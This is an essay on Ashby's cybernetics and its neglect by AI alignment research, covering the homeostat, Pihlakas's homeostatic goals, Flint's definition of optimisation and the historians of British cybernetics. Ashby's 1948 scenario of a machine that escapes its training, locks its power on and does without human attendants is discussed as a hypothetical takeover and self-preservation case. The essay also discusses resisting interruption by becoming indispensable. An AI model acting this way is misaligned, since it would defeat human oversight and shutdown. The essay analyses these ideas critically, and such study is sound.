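In the 1948 article, Ashby compared two ways to build a machine that plays chess. One was to program a computer with its designer's criteria for a good position. Ashby called this a "slave-brain" and thought its strategy could never be better than its designer's. He was wrong, because a chess program can beat its programmers by using their criteria to look further ahead than they can. The other way was to build a much larger homeostat and tell it only when it had made an illegal move or when a game had ended in mate. It would play terribly at first, then drop the moves that led to losses,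 and might eventually play better than its designer.

Ashby then imagined such a machine working on the world's political and economic problems. It might take in vast tables of statistics and issue instructions that gradually solved the problems, even though the instructions made little sense to the people carrying them out. He saw at least two disadvantages.

The first was what he called temperament. A designer has to fix many details arbitrarily, such as the voltage on the valves, and these choices may affect everything the machine does. One machine might attempt every problem with immediate violent activity, while another might keep collecting information as long as any doubt remained. Ashby thought the designer would give the machine some temperament whether he meant to or not, and that it would show in ways too subtle for the designer to understand.

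The second, perhaps the more serious in his view, was selfishness. The machine would "judge the appropriateness of an action by how the feedback affects itself", whether or not the action was good for people. The slave-brain would cause no trouble, because its designer could understand it. People would heavily train the more powerful machine to act for their benefit, but Ashby thought it was bound to recover from this training as its powers developed.

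Ashby described how the machine's plans might focus more and more on its supply of power and the price of its valves. Once the world depended on those plans, people would accept as reasonable its suggestions to bury it deep underground and lock its power switches in the "on" position. A growing share of the national budget would go to the machine. People might hardly notice when it arranged for automatic factories to deliver valves directly to it, or realise that it had decided it could do without its human attendants. Ashby suggested that the simplest way to find out how it would all end was to "make the thing and see".

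Alignment researchers would recognize much of this, including the training that doesn't last and the gradual loss of control through steps that look reasonable. But Ashby gave little argument for his claim that the machine was bound to recover from its training. The homeostat offers some support, since it abandoned old settings when its circumstances changed, but it did so only when those settings stopped working. A machine whose trainers kept rewarding it for helping people might never need to change.

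An ultrastable machine also doesn't have to be selfish. The relay in the homeostat responded to the homeostat's own magnets because Ashby wired it that way. For his intelligence amplifier in 1956, he proposed a signal that showed whether conditions in society were acceptable. A machine with that signal would judge actions by their effect on those conditions rather than on itself. It might still protect its power supply if it could predict that conditions would get worse if it lost power, but its reason would differ from the one Ashby gave in 1948.

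### Goals that a system can satisfy

In a 2025 forum post, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have goals more like an animal's needs. An animal needs food, water, warmth and company, and too much of any of them does harm. Pihlakas noticed very little, if any, discussion of such goals in alignment. Alignment writers often imagine an agent that maximises one quantity without limit, and their standard example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

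He proposes giving the agent a target for each need and a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from it:

score = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − tᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the amount the agent has of the i-th thing, tᵢ is the target, and wᵢ is how much that need matters. Suppose an agent needs ten units of food and ten of water a day. It can have nine of each, or twenty of food and no water. An agent that maximised the total would choose the second option, because 20 is more than 18, and would go thirsty. With equal weights of 1, the formula gives the first option −(1 + 1) = −2 and the second −(100 + 100) = −200, so the agent takes nine of each.

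Pihlakas expects several benefits. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then rest. It would have less reason to do anything extreme, because it would lose more by neglecting its other needs than it would gain. Since it would expect people to change its targets, it wouldn't have to plan far ahead and would have no strong reason to resist a new target or an interruption.

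The formula doesn't quite produce the resting agent Pihlakas describes. An agent that has made 100 paperclips may still think there is a small chance that it miscounted. Counting again would slightly reduce the penalty it expects, so it would keep counting unless something else discouraged it. Pihlakas recognises this danger with safety checks, since an agent might use the resources of the whole universe to carry them out. He wants the value of further checks to diminish, but a diminishing value may never reach zero. The homeostat's second loop had a stopping point, because the switches stayed still whether a magnet was at 5° or 40°.

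A stopping point wouldn't solve every problem either. The homeostat couldn't look ahead, but a system that could might act now to keep its essential variables within limits for years. Pihlakas accepts that a need can be bounded at any one time but unbounded over time, as when a person's appetite for novelty is satisfied today and returns tomorrow. A machine that needs only a fixed amount of electricity each day still needs it indefinitely, so it may act to keep its switches locked on.

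Pihlakas thinks that homeostatic goals naturally make an agent easier to interrupt, while Ashby, who built the homeostat, expected a more powerful version to make itself impossible to switch off. These views nearly contradict each other, partly because the two writers imagine different essential variables. Ashby's machine responds to its own condition, whereas Pihlakas would include avoiding harm to its operators among the agent's goals. How far ahead the system plans also matters. Ashby's planning machine avoids being shut down by becoming too important, and Pihlakas lists as an open problem that a system may do this.

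In the post, Pihlakas mentions control theory and cybernetics as close parallels to his proposal. He finds it curious that cybernetics developed largely apart from AI, and asks why nobody talks about "cybernetic alignment". He doesn't mention Ashby.

### Optimising without an optimiser

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) comes closer to Ashby's way of describing systems. Flint calls a physical process an optimising system if it moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed. He doesn't look for a separate optimiser within the system. The thermostat, the heater and the air in the living room together form an optimising system, because the room returns to about 20 °C from many other temperatures. Ashby likewise treated an animal and its environment as one system.

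The resemblance doesn't show that Flint took anything from Ashby. Flint connects his definition to dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time, and Ashby used the same kind of mathematics.

Ashby distinguishes systems that can rewire themselves from systems that can't, a distinction Flint's definition leaves out. An ordinary automatic pilot and an ultrastable one can both keep an aeroplane level in turbulence. If a mechanic connected them to the wing flaps the wrong way round, only the ultrastable one could recover, by trying other wiring as the miswired thermostat does. By Flint's definition, the ultrastable pilot would simply count as more robust, because it reaches the target despite more kinds of disturbance.

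Ashby pointed out that an observer who counts all the variables will find no essential difference between a stable system and an ultrastable one. The difference appears only when the observer separates the main variables from the settings. An observer who wants to know whether an AI system can change its own rules therefore has to make the same separation.

### Is the neglect a loss?

Researchers in artificial life have continued to use ultrastability on a small scale. Besides Di Paolo's robots, examples include *Ashby's mobile homeostat* (Battle, 2014), which put an unmodified homeostat into a simulated robot to see whether it could adapt to its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues, who revised the good regulator theorem, also work in artificial life. But Di Paolo told his students in 2006 that there were "not many ultrastable robots around", and that researchers in AI and robotics had hardly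 put Ashby's ideas into practice.

That makes sense, because the homeostat got very little information from a failed setting. It didn't record how badly the setting had failed or which change would have helped. Battle found that adding units made the search longer. People who train neural networks use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each setting would affect the error and then adjusts all the settings to reduce it. It can adjust billions of settings, where a random search would be hopeless. Gradient descent doesn't derive from the homeostat, and people who use it have no need for the homeostat's switches.

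This defence is convincing about the search, but the 1948 warning doesn't depend on how a machine searches. If a machine keeps whatever settings satisfy its feedback, what matters is what the feedback measures, whether the machine found the settings by chance or by gradient descent. Di Paolo's question about where to put the limits also applies however the machine searches, as does the question of whether a system can reach the rule that defines its own failures.

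Arguably, alignment researchers found these problems without Ashby's help. Amodei and colleagues described systems that score well without doing what people wanted, and they didn't need the homeostat to do so. Pihlakas arrived at bounded goals from biology, economics, and staff-scheduling software that he says has worked well for 15 years. For the most part, then, alignment researchers have missed only an early statement of ideas they later worked out themselves.

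The case that alignment research lost something by overlooking Ashby is strongest for homeostatic goals, because they have had so little discussion. Anyone who proposes them as a route to safety should address Ashby's machine, which had such goals and still ended up in control of its own power supply.

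## What have historians recovered of British cybernetics, and has it reached alignment writers?

Since the late 1990s, Ashby's family and a few historians have recovered his private journal, put it online and published the first detailed accounts of how he worked. This work has had no visible effect on the arguments of Yampolskiy, Wentworth, or Chin and colleagues. They rely on Ashby's textbook and on papers from 1958 and 1970, all of which were available before the recovery began.

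### The missing notebooks

In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, Cosma Shalizi recalls that in the 1990s he could find almost nothing substantial about Ashby, and that even Heims's history of the American cyberneticians mentioned Ashby only in passing. Ashby's own writing was easier to get. Conant (1981) had collected his papers in one volume, *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, and *Design for a Brain* was still in print in the early 1990s. Ashby had also once been mildly famous. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* described his proposed machine and compared it to a bulldozer that amplifies its driver's muscles.

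Ashby's journal, the best source for a history, seemed to have disappeared. In the late 1990s Peter Asaro was reading the correspondence of Heinz von Foerster, who had brought Ashby to Illinois, and found a rumour that Ashby had told his wife on his deathbed to destroy the notebooks. Asaro thought this out of character and wrote to Ashby's former students and colleagues, to librarians, and even to unrelated people named Ashby. In 1999 the Principia Cybernetica website put *An Introduction to Cybernetics* online, and its editor then introduced Asaro to two of Ashby's grandsons. Ashby's daughters had kept the notebooks safe for years, not quite knowing what to do with them.

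Ashby's family gave his journal, papers and correspondence to the British Library in 2003. In March 2004, Asaro, Andrew Pickering and John Wedge held a centenary conference at the University of Illinois, and on its last day the family announced plans to put the journal online, which took another four years. The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive holds 7,189 numbered pages in 25 volumes and more than 1,600 index cards, with links based on Ashby's own keywords. In 2009 the archive added transcripts of over 2,300 summaries that he had written at the ends of entries, so readers can avoid much of his handwriting. In 2021 it added *The Origin of Adaptation*, a 196-page booklet that he wrote in 1941 and never published.

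A reader can use the index to follow an idea as it develops. The journal has an entry on an amplifier for information on page 3610, one on intelligence as the power of selection on page 4186, and one on a "Million I.Q. engine" ninety pages later. It also contains things Ashby would hardly have published. In June 1944 he planned to write about politics and economics to make a stir, and to look for a dogmatic statement he could contradict in public, "the bigger the authority who makes it the better".

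### Mechanisms and amplifiers

In *The Mechanical Mind in History*, Husbands, Holland and Wheeler (2008) object to histories of AI that begin in the later 1950s with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose early programs reasoned by manipulating symbols. They give much of the book to the British cyberneticians, whom they think historians have often overlooked. They call Ashby the most important theorist of cybernetics after Wiener, and note that he wrote about feedback in adaptive systems in 1940, three years before the paper by Wiener and two colleagues that stirred up American interest in the subject.

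Historians of British cybernetics soon began to use Ashby's journal as a source. *The Ratio Club*, by Husbands and Holland, opens with his entry of 20 September 1949, in which Ashby, then in his mid-forties, wondered how he had got into a new discussion group with "no professors and only young people allowed in".

*From Mechanisms of Adaptation to Intelligence Amplifiers* (Asaro 2008), a chapter in the same book, explains what kind of machine Ashby thought the brain was and how someone might build its principles into an artificial device, according to Husbands and colleagues' summary. The title presents the amplifier as the outcome of the work on adaptation, and the journal supports that order. A reader who knows only the 1956 paper could easily take it for an isolated speculation.

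Asaro's *Working Models and the Synthetic Method* had already treated the homeostat as a piece of scientific equipment. It compares the homeostat with the "tortoise", a small robot built by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, and treats both as working models that connected neurons with behaviour. Asaro's evidence is the machines and what their makers wrote about them. In the 1940s nobody could trace how a kitten's nerve cells led it to sit at a safe distance from a fire, but anyone could open the homeostat and see which switch had moved before the magnets settled. If a mechanism that simple could adapt, an animal's adaptive behaviour did not require anything beyond mechanism.

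### Pickering's unknowable world

Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) discusses Ashby alongside Walter, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, the psychiatrist R. D. Laing and the management theorist Stafford Beer, and its topics range from robotics to tantric yoga. Pickering contends that they all saw the world as "ultimately unknowable", with new things always emerging. On this view, they kept experimenting because nobody could know enough to plan everything in advance.

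The homeostat is Pickering's best evidence. In *Cyborg Spirituality* he says the cyberneticians saw the brain as an organ for getting along "in a world that can always surprise us", with the homeostat as the model for it. In the Santiago Boys interview *Andy Pickering*, he adds that the homeostat wasn't trying to understand the world.

This is accurate about the homeostat and doesn't contradict Asaro. The homeostat modelled a brain but contained no model of its surroundings. The two historians disagree about Ashby's later work. Pickering has mostly written about the years before 1960, when Ashby worked in psychiatry. Asaro has also studied the last few years of Ashby's life, and the centenary conference programme, preserved in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, lists Asaro's talk as "Ashby's Embodied Representations". The good regulator theorem dates from those last years. Conant and Ashby's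 claim that the brain models its environment is hard to reconcile with the idea that Ashby thought the world was unknowable.

As a result, alignment researchers who learned of Ashby through the theorem know him for claiming that every good regulator must be a model. Readers who learned of him through Pickering have nearly the opposite idea of him, because they know him for building a machine that worked without a model.

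"Unknowable" could also mean either that the world keeps producing things no one could have foreseen, or that it follows fixed laws too complex for a mind of limited size. Ashby's remarks mostly suggest the second. The Cybernetics Society has published more than 150 aphorisms from his card index, including one that says no mammal will ever completely understand the mammalian brain. That limit lies in the mammal, and it resembles the law of requisite variety. Another aphorism, "No man knows what to do against the really new", is close to Pickering's view. But Ashby also insisted that a system "can adapt only to what is constant". Even the homeostat could find settings that held only if its operator then left the connections alone for a while. The cards are undated and the family had not finished checking the transcripts, so no single aphorism is strong evidence of what Ashby thought.

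Pickering says in *The Science of the Unknowable* that academics find it hard to imagine a world they cannot represent and know, and that he writes the history of cybernetics partly to help them do so. This aim gives him more reason to dwell on the homeostat than on the theorems. He also discusses Ashby's general theory, however. A review in boundary 2 online quotes him describing Ashby's cybernetics as a "supremely general and protean science", in which the brain eventually lost its central place.

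*Cybernetics in Action*, another review of Pickering's book, describes the book's protagonists as underdogs who had only partial success in gaining academic recognition or even a permanent job. Ashby fits this description poorly, since he held hospital posts for most of three decades and then a university chair. He was an outsider only in that for years he did his theoretical work in his spare time, and his wife later called it a hobby.

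### What the hospitals add

The psychiatric work that Pickering recovered includes at least one case that bears on AI. In a 1954 paper on cybernetics and psychiatry, Ashby discussed a child who had never been able to feel pain and so injured himself "seriously and incessantly". Ashby supposed that heredity sets the limits on an animal's essential variables and sometimes sets them wrongly. In such a child, the mechanisms that search for better behaviour might work perfectly and still do nothing about the injuries, because the injuries would not pass any limit that could start the search.

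The child's missing limit is like the conditions that the designer of Ashby's social machine forgot to state. Readers of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* wouldn't come across the case, because Ashby kept psychiatry out of that book apart from a paragraph in the preface.

### Newer histories

Williams's (2024) Oxford thesis on the Ratio Club, *A serendipity of mavericks*, draws heavily on archives to describe how Britain experienced cybernetics between 1949 and 1959. Williams complains that cybernetics "has all but vanished from the historical gaze". That seems too strong given the books by Pickering and by Husbands and colleagues, though those books may have reached few historians outside the speciality.

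The Royal Signals Institution's *Turing, Cybernetics and the Forgotten Histories of AI* reports a lecture by Colin Williams, who apparently also wrote the thesis. He described early work on machine intelligence as a struggle between two visions, cybernetics and "algorithmic AI". Like the thesis, the lecture treats British cybernetics as a movement and Ashby as one member of it, so readers who want to know what he proved will still need his own papers.

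### Two groups that hardly meet

Alignment writers who don't cite Ashby have little reason to cite historians of his work. Those who do cite him need a definition or a theorem, and a history can't replace the original as a source for either. A writer could have read all of Pickering and still have cited only the 1956 textbook, so citations can't show what alignment writers have read.

The few points of contact are slight. A bibliographic database for historians of science lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among works similar to Asaro's chapter, presumably because both cover artificial intelligence. At the centenary conference, Kevin Warwick asked in a talk whether Ashby was the "Grandfather of the Matrix", after the film in which machines rule humanity. Warwick thought the film's premise quite realistic as an extension of Ashby's ideas. In 2022 the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive added a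 page on research by Ashby's grandson Mick into "ethical regulators", which builds on the law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem. To judge by the name, the aim is close to that of alignment research.

Other historians dismissed worries about superintelligence. Husbands and colleagues ended their introduction to *The Mechanical Mind in History* (2008) by rejecting the "wild ravings" of people who expected to download their minds into silicon and who also claimed that superintelligent robots would enslave us. Yet Ashby, one of the book's heroes, had worried about much the same thing in 1948. Readers who shared that worry would have found little encouragement in the book to see Ashby as an ally.

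### Why Ashby went unread

The usual explanation starts with the workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, where John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky set out the programme they called artificial intelligence. Husbands and colleagues describe how programs that manipulated symbols came to dominate the study of machine intelligence. This work attracted money and industrial support in the 1960s, while the influence of cybernetics declined. Newell and Simon knew cybernetics well, so the first generation can't have overlooked it through ignorance, though their students might have.

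Historians have good evidence for this split, but the split explains only part of the neglect. The approaches that descend from cybernetics, including neural networks, returned to the centre of AI from the late 1980s, well before most alignment research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about machine learning, not symbolic logic. At most, the split explains why alignment writers' teachers and textbooks left Ashby out. It doesn't explain why machine learning researchers neglected Ashby but took up neural networks, which had been out of favour for some of the same years.

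Historians disagree about why cybernetics declined. Malapi-Nelson (2015) notes that people usually blame external causes such as a lack of funding. He looks for the cause within the theory, in how Ashby and John von Neumann understood what a machine is. If he is right, AI researchers had intellectual reasons to move on, and more funding wouldn't have kept them reading Ashby.

Another possibility is that British cybernetics left too little on paper. *The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) contrasts the Ratio Club, which exerted its influence through its members, with the American Macy conferences, whose published transcripts gave them wide influence. This difference may well explain why so few people have heard of the club. It explains much less about Ashby, because he also took part in the Macy meetings and published two books and many papers.

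Some writers blame cybernetics for cutting itself off. Pickering complains of the "insularity of present-day cybernetics", whose mainstream ignores scholars in his own field, such as Bruno Latour and Donna Haraway, although their work has cybernetic roots. But his complaint is about what cyberneticians fail to read, so it doesn't explain why alignment researchers might neglect cybernetics.

Ashby's language is an obstacle for some readers. Baez got stuck on the notation of the 1970 paper. Shalizi, who likes *Design for a Brain* very much and finds it clear and even elegant, admits in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* that he sometimes has to stop and translate it into modern terms. Ashby wrote "equilibrium" where a mathematician would now write "attractor", meaning any pattern of behaviour that a system settles into, which may be a repeating cycle rather than a state of rest. Shalizi also objects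 to Ashby's claim that all isolated systems with fixed laws go towards equilibrium, because some chaotic systems wander through almost all of their possible states and never settle.

Still, these are two expert readers, and both kept reading long enough to say exactly what was wrong. The textbook needs only elementary algebra. The old notation probably slows people down once they start reading Ashby, but there is no sign that it stopped alignment researchers from starting.

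The best-supported explanation for the neglect of Ashby is the habit of citing recent work, since so few of the references in prominent alignment papers are as old as his. But that habit wouldn't explain ignoring the historians, because *The Mechanical Mind in History* (2008) and *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) appeared only a few years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If alignment researchers do ignore these books, a likelier reason is that a history covering psychiatry, theatre and the counterculture doesn't look useful for supervising a language model. This is a guess, since none of them has explained why they left the books out.

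Finally, people may know Ashby only through other people's versions of him. According to the Cybernetics Society, the usual statement of his law is "Variety absorbs Variety", but Ashby wrote that "only variety can destroy variety", so even cyberneticians repeat a reworded version of his most famous sentence. People pass on the good regulator theorem in a similar way, by repeating its title. Slogans spread easily because people can use them without reading the book, and a writer who knows the slogan may not read the pages around it, where Ashby put his conditions.

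This can't be the full explanation, even for the writers who use Ashby, since Yampolskiy quoted Ashby's 1958 paper at length and still drew a conclusion that Ashby had not drawn.
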